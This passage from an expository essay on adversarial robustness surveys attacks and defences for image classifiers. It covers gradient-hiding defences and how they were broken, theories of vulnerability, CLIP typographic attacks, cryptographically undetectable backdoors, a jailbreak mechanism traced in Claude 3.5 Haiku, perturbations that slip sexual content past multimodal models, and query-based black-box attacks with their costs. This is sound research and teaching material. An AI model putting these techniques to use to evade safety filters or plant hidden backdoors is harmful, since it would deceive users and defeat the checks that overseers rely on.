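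For the linear cat classifier, the inner step can be solved exactly. The worst change lowers a cat's total by 75, which is ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training can counter this by shrinking weights that contribute little to recognising cats, or by increasing the margin by which cats are correctly classified.

For a neural network, finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random change within the limit, takes a small step in the direction the gradient indicates, pulls back any number that has moved too far, and repeats. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on individual pictures, and the resulting losses were all very similar. This suggests that PGD usually comes close to the worst case but does not prove it, because a much worse change could exist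 that none of the runs reached.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value in a picture by up to 8 levels out of 255. An ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% under the researchers' strongest PGD attack. They called the 45.8% result "still far from satisfactory", but also wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach."

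Adversarial training lowers accuracy, and it requires a large network and a multi-step attack on every batch of images. Some small networks that could learn the task well through ordinary training learned nothing useful through adversarial training and assigned every image to the same class.

### Certified defence by randomised smoothing

A robust score such as 45.8% measures how a network did against a particular attack, and someone may find a better attack. Certified defences aim to prove that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved such a guarantee for a simple method that works with very large networks.

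The method wraps an existing classifier in a new one. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each copy, asks the original classifier to label them all, and answers with the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the original classifier gives the most likely label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, then the new classifier's answer stays the same for every picture within the Euclidean distance

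R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of "cat" labels can't drop suddenly. Cohen and colleagues worked out that this share falls fastest for a classifier whose boundary between cats and dogs is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for this classifier, the share is still about 75% after a change of length 0.3, and it reaches 50% only at 0.64.

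The proof requires only the frequencies of the labels, not knowledge of how the original classifier works. Anyone can estimate these frequencies by running the classifier many times, though using estimates means the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than with certainty. This method lets people prove something useful about a network whose workings nobody understands, which matters for the argument about open models. However, the certified distance will be tiny unless the classifier recognises noisy pictures well.

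Even a good certified distance is small. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over 150,528 numbers, moves each of them by less than half a brightness level. The attacker in the linear example moved each number by 0.01, a change of length about 3.9. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against changes of length 0.5, and for 12% against changes of length 3. More noise gives a longer certified distance but hides details that the classifier needs. The classifier they used for length 3 recognised only 44% of unaltered pictures, compared with 67% for the one used for length 0.5.

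### Defences that hid their gradients

Most published defences had no such proof, and their scores were only as reliable as the attacks used to test them. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score cannot be right, because a change of just over 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey. The defence had been tested only against the fast gradient sign method.

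Many defences stopped attacks of this kind by hiding the gradient. Suppose the linear cat classifier first rounds every number to the nearest tenth. Raising a pixel from 0.66 to 0.661 now has no effect, because both values round to 0.7. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it goes nowhere. But if the pixel values are evenly spread, about a tenth of them are so close to a rounding point that a change of 0.01 in the attacker's preferred direction carries them across it, and each of those jumps by a full 0.1. That makes about 15,000 jumps, and

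15,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 75.

Rounding leaves the attack exactly as strong as before. The attacker can also recover the direction that rounding hides by computing the gradient as if the classifier didn't round.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, but seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker set in each defence's original paper.

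One of the six was thermometer encoding, which resembles the rounding example. It turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Other defences hid the gradient by adding randomness, since a gradient computed for one random choice may not apply to the next. Athalye and colleagues overcame this by averaging the gradient over many random choices. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed resizing and padding each picture at random, had dismissed a similar attack as "computationally impossible". A third group of defences used so many steps of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew too large to use.

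| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy in its authors' own tests | Accuracy against Athalye and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the picture closer to typical ones before classifying it | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
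| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used a form of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below the reported figures. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training gave a worse result than adversarial training alone, because the encoding hid the gradient and so weakened the attacks used in training.

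Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that an attack without the gradient does better than an attack with it, which should not happen because the attacker with the gradient has more information. Another is that an attack fails on some pictures even when the attacker may change them without limit. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this was a mistake, because the five signs don't identify every hidden gradient.

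A better test is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that rejects security through obscurity, as EleutherAI's slogan does. The rule still allows secrets, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't work them out by querying the system.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive testing, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had made the defences any better. They picked thirteen from three leading conferences and broke all of them, reducing accuracy well below the reported figures and, for most, to the level of a classifier with no defence. They contacted every team beforehand, and all but one, which didn't reply,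 acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have produced a mistake. One of the thirteen defences deliberately destroyed useful gradients by passing on only the largest activations in each layer, and it also failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original tests. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so they concluded that adaptive testing "cannot be automated".

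The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. But every defence chosen was reported on, and reviewers at selective conferences had found all thirteen convincing. Even experts who had the code struggled to tell working defences from broken ones.

### Robust accuracy today

The leaderboard RobustBench is meant to make such claims comparable. It ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, counts 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, the newest from 2024. That list's limit on alterations is 8 brightness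 levels out of 255, the same as in Mądry and colleagues' tests.

The best robust accuracy is at least 71.1%, the score of the top-ranked model, from 2023, in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a tracker that lists only three of the leaderboard's models and none from 2024. A 2021 model also listed there scored 66.1%. Both scores are a large improvement on the 45.8% of 2017, especially since they were measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than PGD alone. Still, a classifier is far from secure if it mislabels more than a quarter of small images under attack, with only ten classes to choose from.

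Any such score is an upper limit, because a new attack can only lower it. A fixed set of attacks cannot replace the tailored ones that Tramèr and colleagues recommend, and RobustBench describes the two as complementary. The score is also a poor guide to robustness against other kinds of change. Athalye and colleagues note that training against changes whose size is measured one way gives only limited protection against changes measured another way.

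Making a classifier more robust still tends to reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes an addition to adversarial training that raised one network's robust accuracy by about five percentage points but slightly lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures, which the paper describes as a common trade-off. A company that sells a classifier may find this hard to accept, because its customers see the ordinary mistakes and may never face an attack.

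General-purpose AI models that can read images have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly altered pictures so that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would mistake one person for another or fail to recognise sexual content. Over hundreds of attempts on six models, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. The researchers did not have these models' weights, so they designed the alterations to fool public models and relied on them transferring. They deliberately used only basic methods about a decade old, so their success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

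Refusal training doesn't help against these attacks, because the model misreads the picture and then answers as accurately as that misreading allows. For instance, someone who sends a photo of a medicine and asks whether it is safe in pregnancy might get a correct answer about a different medicine.

### A weakness without a location

The linear cat classifier has no single faulty weight for a programmer to find. Each weight contributes 0.0005 to the total shift of 75, so setting a thousand weights to zero would reduce the shift by only 0.5. Setting half of them to zero would still leave a shift of about 38, and would discard half of what the classifier uses to recognise cats. The same weights make both recognition and the attack possible, so the classifier has no equivalent of the missing length check in a buffer overflow.

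The weakness affects nearly all pictures, not just a few unusual ones. Szegedy and colleagues reported finding an adversarial example for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes barely visible patterns, each of which causes a classifier to mislabel most pictures it is added to.

Accuracy on ordinary test data does not measure vulnerability to adversarial examples. The digit-reading network with an error rate of 1.64% was an excellent classifier by that standard, and adversarial training would have made many such networks look slightly worse. A developer who chooses between models by their accuracy can therefore end up with the less secure one.

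Throughout this period, researchers had the weights, the gradients and often the training data, and they wrote thousands of papers on adversarial examples without solving the problem. This gives some reason to doubt that opening the strongest language models would soon lead to secure ones, although language models differ from image classifiers and may need different defences.

Openness helped researchers discover which defences were ineffective. The code for all thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study was available publicly or on request, and Athalye and colleagues found the hidden gradients by examining how each defence computed its answers. If the models had been accessible only through an API, people might have trusted some of those defences for much longer. The approaches that survived this scrutiny, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, do not depend on knowing why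 the networks fail.

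## Why adversarial examples exist and what looking inside reveals

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing protect networks to some degree, but nobody has settled why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. A correct explanation would tell a developer what to look for in a model and what to change. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different advice.

| Proposed cause | What a vulnerability would be | What a developer should do |
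| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-linear behaviour | A direction in which thousands of tiny changes add up | Build less linear networks, or train against such changes |
| Predictive patterns that people cannot see | A real regularity in the data that a small change can reverse | Stop the network from using such patterns, at some cost in accuracy |
| High-dimensional geometry | The boundary between two classes, which runs close to almost every input | Very little, unless inputs can vary in fewer ways |
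| Too little data | A region where the training examples left the boundary in the wrong place | Collect or generate many more examples |
| Computational hardness | The gap between the classifier that training finds and a robust one that exists | Change the task, because no practical training method will close the gap |
| Superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions | An overlap between unrelated concepts | Give the concepts more room, or store fewer of them |

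### Patterns that people cannot see

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks' near-linear behaviour, which is how the cat classifier's total could shift by 75 when no pixel changed visibly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that some adversarial examples work where a network is not behaving linearly, and that less linear networks have not proved harder to fool. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives so many pixels weights that make no sense to people.

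Their own answer is that those weights are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that on average it points towards the right class. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

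E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose the cat photos in a training set all came from a camera that brightens every other column of pixels by one level out of 255. No person would notice the stripes, but a network trained only for accuracy would learn to use them to identify cats. The stripes are a useful feature because they predict the label, but they aren't robust, because an attacker who may change each pixel by two levels can erase them from a cat photo and add them to a dog photo.

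To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture so that an ordinary network would assign it to a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A person would see an obvious cat labelled "deer", for instance. The researchers then trained a fresh network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

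| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (nine broad classes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, every class relabelled as the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because every cat in it was labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would call every real cat a deer and score zero. The network could only have got 43.7% right by learning from the tiny alterations, so they must have contained something that distinguishes real deer from other animals. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the same design to five collections of medical images.

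This also explains transfer, where an alteration that fools one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar pictures will pick up similar invisible patterns. If the weakness comes from the data, keeping a network's weights secret doesn't hide it, because an attacker can often find it in another network trained on similar pictures.

This explanation suggests defending a network by removing the fragile patterns from its training data. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding each picture to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures got 21.9% right under attack, compared with 0% for one trained on the originals and 70.9% for one trained adversarially. The result supports the explanation, but the defence is weak. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues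 (2026) repeated the experiment with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels and got only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the network trained on rebuilt pictures had gone back to relying on fragile patterns. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made of fragile ones, so cleaning the data does not determine how a network will use it.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had similarly proposed that a fragile feature might respond to a small but informative part of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A developer who trained a network to ignore such features would also discard evidence about cats and dogs.

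### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Preetum Nakkiran (2019) replied to Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made adversarial examples that fooled one network but were designed not to fool others trained in the same way. A network trained on these examples learned nothing that helped it classify ordinary pictures. Crawford and colleagues reproduced both papers' results. In their tests, a new network classified 62.0% of CIFAR-10 correctly after training on ordinary adversarial examples with random wrong labels, but only 11.3%, about as good as guessing, after training on Nakkiran's kind.

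Crawford and colleagues conclude that an attack can exploit either quirks of one network's weights or patterns that similar networks all use, and they measured how often each happens. They trained four other networks, identical to the target except for their random starting weights, and checked whether an altered picture changed those networks' answers too. When the attacker could change each pixel by only one level, 64% of successful attacks barely affected the other networks, so they relied on quirks of the target's weights. At eight levels, almost no attacks relied on such quirks, because the attacker had enough room to forge the shared patterns.

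The quirks are also easier to remove. Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the picture returned 86% of them to the right class, but under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks weights that can change slightly with little harm, made the quirks much rarer. It did not make the shared patterns harder to forge. An attacker could still do so with an average change of about 3 levels, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network. A defence tested only against weak attacks could therefore seem effective without solving the larger problem.

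The shared patterns may be less broadly useful than Ilyas and colleagues thought. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concluded that they are shortcuts, which help when a network learns from labels but not when it learns in other ways. *Natural Jammers* also identifies ordinary, unaltered test pictures that standard networks get wrong and robust ones get right, and attributes these mistakes to fragile patterns that point to the wrong label. If so, the patterns sometimes cause mistakes even when nobody is attacking.

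### Geometry, data and computation

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked in their title, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* For some kinds of data the answer is yes, whatever the classifier. A simple case shows why. Suppose each picture is a list of 150,528 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and a classifier calls half of all such pictures cats and the other half dogs. The defender's best boundary is a flat one. A picture's distance from a flat boundary is the size of a single number drawn from a bell curve, and only about one dog in 370 is more than 3 away from the cats. The whole picture has a typical length of

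√150,528 ≈ 388,

so a change of less than 1% is enough to carry nearly every dog across. Any other boundary that splits the pictures in half does no better.

However, real photographs are not random numbers. Ilyas and colleagues point out that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on such photographs, which would be impossible if the argument fully applied to them. Human vision also classifies cats and dogs fairly robustly.

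Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently classifies as a cat. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as a cat with 90% confidence. They then counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. The count was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of any one class. The set therefore includes an enormous number of images that look like static to a person, and it fills so much of the input space that any image of a dog is close to it.

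Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller sets. Even the most robust network, with a robust accuracy of about 71%, had a set that varied in some 250 directions, although a few of its samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. The correlation does not show that a larger set makes a network more vulnerable. Every search began from noise, so a network that classifies noise as a cat after a small change will almost automatically have a high count of directions. The count and the vulnerability may therefore be two measurements of the same thing. The result still illustrates the defender's problem, since nobody can inspect a set of that size.

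*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which an accurate classifier can be learned from a single example, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs. This is the most hopeful explanation, because developers know how to get more data. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of this approach in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Using large amounts of computing power and artificially generated training pictures, they reached a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10 and predicted that further scaling would level off near 90%. Human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some of the altered pictures no longer show what their label says.

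Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, they constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and the data is sufficient to identify it, but no efficient learning method of a very broad type can find it. An accurate but fragile classifier is easy to find. This shows that such tasks can exist, though recognising cats may not be one of them. Ilyas and colleagues note that the construction works by adding a faint signal to each input that gives away the answer, much like the camera's stripes.

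### Concepts that share the same neurons

Interpretability researchers find many neurons hard to label because each responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is useful for networks like ResNet-18, a common image classifier that has to choose among 1,000 classes using 512 numbers.

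The overlap is harmless on ordinary inputs but gives an attacker an opening. Suppose that 400 other concepts each overlap with "dog" by 0.05. An ordinary picture contains perhaps five of them at full strength, which together add at most 0.25 to the reading for "dog". An attacker who raises all 400 by only 0.05 adds

400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1,

as much as a real dog would. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear cat classifier, with concepts in place of pixels. In a small artificial network, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as overlaps formed.

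Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a task where they could compute the correct answer for any altered input. Each input was a list of numbers in groups, and the correct class was the group with the largest sum. The network had to pass the input through a narrow layer. Attacks succeeded when this layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, and they closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps. With one dimension per class, the network kept the classes apart and none of 1,000 attacks worked.

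They also found a reason why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the groups of numbers varied independently, only 5% of attacks transferred, because separately trained networks arranged their overlaps differently. The rate rose to 98% when the groups rose and fell together in a fixed pattern, which led every network to learn nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence is weaker for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer into image classifiers and again found that attacks followed the overlaps, strongly when the layer had two dimensions for ten classes and only faintly when it had ten. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the classifiers' robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. The remaining weakness may come from overlaps in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only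 that overlap is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that overlap may be the main cause. They showed that adversarial training reduces overlap in artificial networks. For ResNet-18 they had to rely on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The approximation was more accurate for robust versions of ResNet-18, which they take as a sign of less overlap. Attacked pictures also activated 2.8 times as many of the listed directions in the last layer as ordinary ones. However, nobody can yet remove overlap from a real network to see whether the vulnerability disappears. The survey also describes work by Bereska and colleagues (2025), who counted features in another way and found that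 the count sometimes rises as a network becomes more robust.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations can be true together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links the overlap of features inside a network to the invisible patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi trained small networks on data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to fit in. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so the setup nearly guaranteed this result, but the mechanism is plausible. Ilyas and colleagues think their account also explains why robust training needs more data, since a network that cannot use fragile patterns gets less information from each picture.

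The experiments rule out the extreme versions of these explanations. Adversarial examples cannot all be accidents of one network, because the next network learned something from the mislabelled pictures. They cannot all be useful patterns either, because Nakkiran's are not. Today's level of vulnerability is not inevitable, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46% to over 70% on pictures with the same dimensions.

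Researchers still disagree about whether fragility comes from the data or the network. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a property of patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one that lets it overlap with others. The 2.0% that Crawford and colleagues got from cleaned data is evidence that the network is at least partly responsible. No one has measured how much each cause contributes in large networks trained on real data.

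### The neurons in CLIP that read

In at least one case, looking inside a model led researchers to a weakness they could then demonstrate. In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. Two months later, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) described its inner workings in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. For each neuron they studied, they collected the pictures that activated it most and used gradients to generate pictures that activated it even more.

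One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, people in Spider-Man costumes and pictures of the written word "spider". Many other neurons also responded to both a thing and its name. Neuroscientists had reported a similar kind of abstraction in human brains. But if a later layer receives the same signal from an object and from its name, writing the name on something else should make the model misclassify it.

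CLIP classified a green apple as a Granny Smith with 85.6% confidence. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, the model classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. They could also predict less obvious mistakes from the weights. The class "piggy bank" relied heavily on a neuron for money, which responded to dollar signs, and the model classified a picture of a poodle with dollar signs over it as a piggy bank. The researchers called these typographic attacks and noted that they require "no more technology than pen and paper".

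This weakness looks much more like a software bug than the others do, because the researchers could name it, identify the neurons involved and predict which inputs would trigger it. Hufe and colleagues (2025) later used the same kind of analysis to repair part of it. They located the components that carry written words through CLIP and switched them off. This raised accuracy by up to 19.6 percentage points on pictures with misleading labels and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary pictures. The repair also makes the model less useful for reading shop signs, a drawback those figures don't include.

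Researchers needed access to the model's internals to make this finding, but anyone with a pen and API access could have discovered the attack. The weakness was also unusually easy to find because it involved concepts that people already have words for. Looking at the pictures that activate a neuron would not have revealed the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, because people can't see them.

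### How far interpretability has come

Sparse autoencoders can identify millions of directions in a language model, many with a recognisable meaning, so researchers no longer have to examine neurons one at a time. Newer methods trace how some of these directions affect others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied such tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku and worked out why a known jailbreak succeeded. The model began its answer before it had connected the parts of the request and identified the topic, and it then tended to finish its sentence before refusing. This explanation came after the attack had been found, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

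In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help recognise harmful requests from a model's activations. They found that a much simpler method, fitting a single direction to labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, did better. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. The simpler method is useful, but it can find only the kind of thing that someone has already labelled.

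*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains why a long list of directions may mislead. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a network's activations accurately but divide them into the wrong parts, because different lists of directions can fit the same data. The survey also notes that some concepts don't correspond to a single direction, because they vary along a curve or take up several dimensions. It cites Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who looked at the inputs that most strongly activated randomly chosen directions and found a coherent theme about as often as for real neurons. A theme is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it, as the CLIP researchers did with the apple.

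Examining weights and activations has exposed other weaknesses. For example, rare word fragments called glitch tokens make a language model behave erratically, and a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers found these weaknesses individually, and no published method can produce a list of a large model's weaknesses from its weights or show that such a list is complete.

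### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Inspection can provably miss one kind of flaw, a backdoor, even with full access to the model. A backdoor lets whoever planted it get the output they want by making a secret change to any input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a dishonest company could plant a backdoor in a classifier it trains for a customer.

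Their strongest result concerns a simple kind of network whose first layer is random and whose second layer learns. Each unit in the first layer computes

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input, b is a random number and g is a list of random numbers from a bell curve. The dishonest company picks a secret list s and draws each g so that g · s is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Everything else about the training is honest. When the company later adds s to an input, the quantity inside the brackets shifts by about a half-integer, and the cosine changes sign:

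cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b)).

This happens in every unit at once, so the network's total also changes sign, and an approved loan becomes a rejected one or vice versa.

A customer who knew s could quickly check the half-integers. Without s, the customer has to tell the doctored lists from ordinary random ones, which is a version of a problem that cryptographers call continuous learning with errors. They believe no efficient method can solve it, because such a method would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids, or lattices, that no one has solved efficiently despite decades of effort. If they are right, no efficient test can distinguish the doctored network from one trained normally, even with all the weights and the training data. This applies to every efficient interpretability method, present or future.

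The theorem covers only certain simple networks. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a weaker result for classifiers of any kind. Assuming only that secure digital signatures exist, a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who can query the model but not read its weights. Neither result shows that natural weaknesses are undetectable. The proofs depend on someone choosing a secret at random to hide it, but nobody chose the patterns that make an ordinary network mistake a cat for a dog. An attacker with the weights can easily find those patterns by following the gradient.

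The theorem limits what publishing weights can achieve, because outsiders who download a model from a supplier they distrust may be unable to verify that it has no backdoor. But they may be able to protect themselves from a backdoor without finding it. The guarantee of randomised smoothing holds within the certified distance even if the classifier has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some simple tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it.

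### How much of the first premise is true

Researchers can define an adversarial example for an image classifier exactly, compute one in seconds and predict that it will often fool other networks. In small artificial networks, they can also calculate the direction of the perturbation in advance. The first premise of the argument for open models, that nobody can say in general what a vulnerability of a large model looks like, is therefore too strong for image classifiers. But researchers cannot say how much each cause matters in a large network, or list the weaknesses that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

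Several of the best-understood weaknesses persist for a different reason, which is that removing them makes the model less capable. A network that ignores fragile patterns loses accuracy, one that keeps its concepts apart can store fewer of them, and CLIP would perform worse if it couldn't read. Developers also know what causes prompt injection, but no model yet reliably separates instructions from other text. In these cases developers already recognise the flaw, though more insight might help them fix it with less loss of capability, as it did for CLIP's misleading labels.

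In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe an attack on a machine learning product with millions of users by a team that had access to the weights and every other component. They agree that models are hard to control because they are opaque. But many of the flaws they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, rather than in the models themselves, and a programmer could fix them. Even with full access, the attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt.

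## What an API hides and what it still exposes

The attackers whom Evtimov and colleagues describe had access to every component of the product. An API user has access to none of them, and so cannot compute the model's activations or gradients directly. But the provider still has to reveal the model's answers, because customers are paying for them.

The provider can log requests, limit how many each user sends, filter inputs and outputs, replace the model quickly and close accounts. CSET notes that the provider can also make attacks harder by withholding extra information, such as the model's confidence score for each answer.

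Closing accounts is the weakest of these powers at present. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which produced the AI Security Leaderboard. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that banned users open new accounts or go to resellers. Anthropic has stopped people in China from opening accounts, yet Gleave said that "everyone I know in China has a Claude account." He suggested requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the latest model, so that each ban would cost an abuser money.

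### Estimating a gradient from answers

For someone attacking an image classifier, the most useful thing behind the API is the gradient, and the answers can give it away. The toy network with weights 3, −1 and 2 turned the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 into an output of 10. Suppose an attacker can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Raising x₁ to 2.1 gives 10.6 and lowering it to 1.9 gives 9.4, so the output changes by

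(10.6 − 9.4) / 0.2 = 6

for each unit of x₁. Doing the same with x₂ gives −2. Four queries have revealed the whole gradient, (6, −2). They have not revealed the weights, because a network with weights 6, −2 and 1 would give exactly the same answers. But the attacker has no need to know which of the two networks is on the server.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2017) used this method on real classifiers. The method needs many queries. Inception-v3, a network for classifying photographs, takes 268,203 numbers as input, so estimating a single gradient requires 536,406 queries, two for each number, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. *ZOO* therefore estimated the gradient for a few pixels at a time and concentrated on the important ones. Its attacks worked about as well as the best attacks that used the model's weights.

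Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries. They added a random pattern to the whole picture, then subtracted the same pattern from the original, and compared the classifier's confidence in the wrong class they were targeting. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by how much it raised that confidence, gives a rough gradient. They tested this on Inception-v3 with a randomly chosen wrong class for each picture, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255. The last column below shows the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, which Clarifai, a company with an image-recognition API, charged beyond a small free allowance.

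| What the API returns | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries per picture | Approximate price per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

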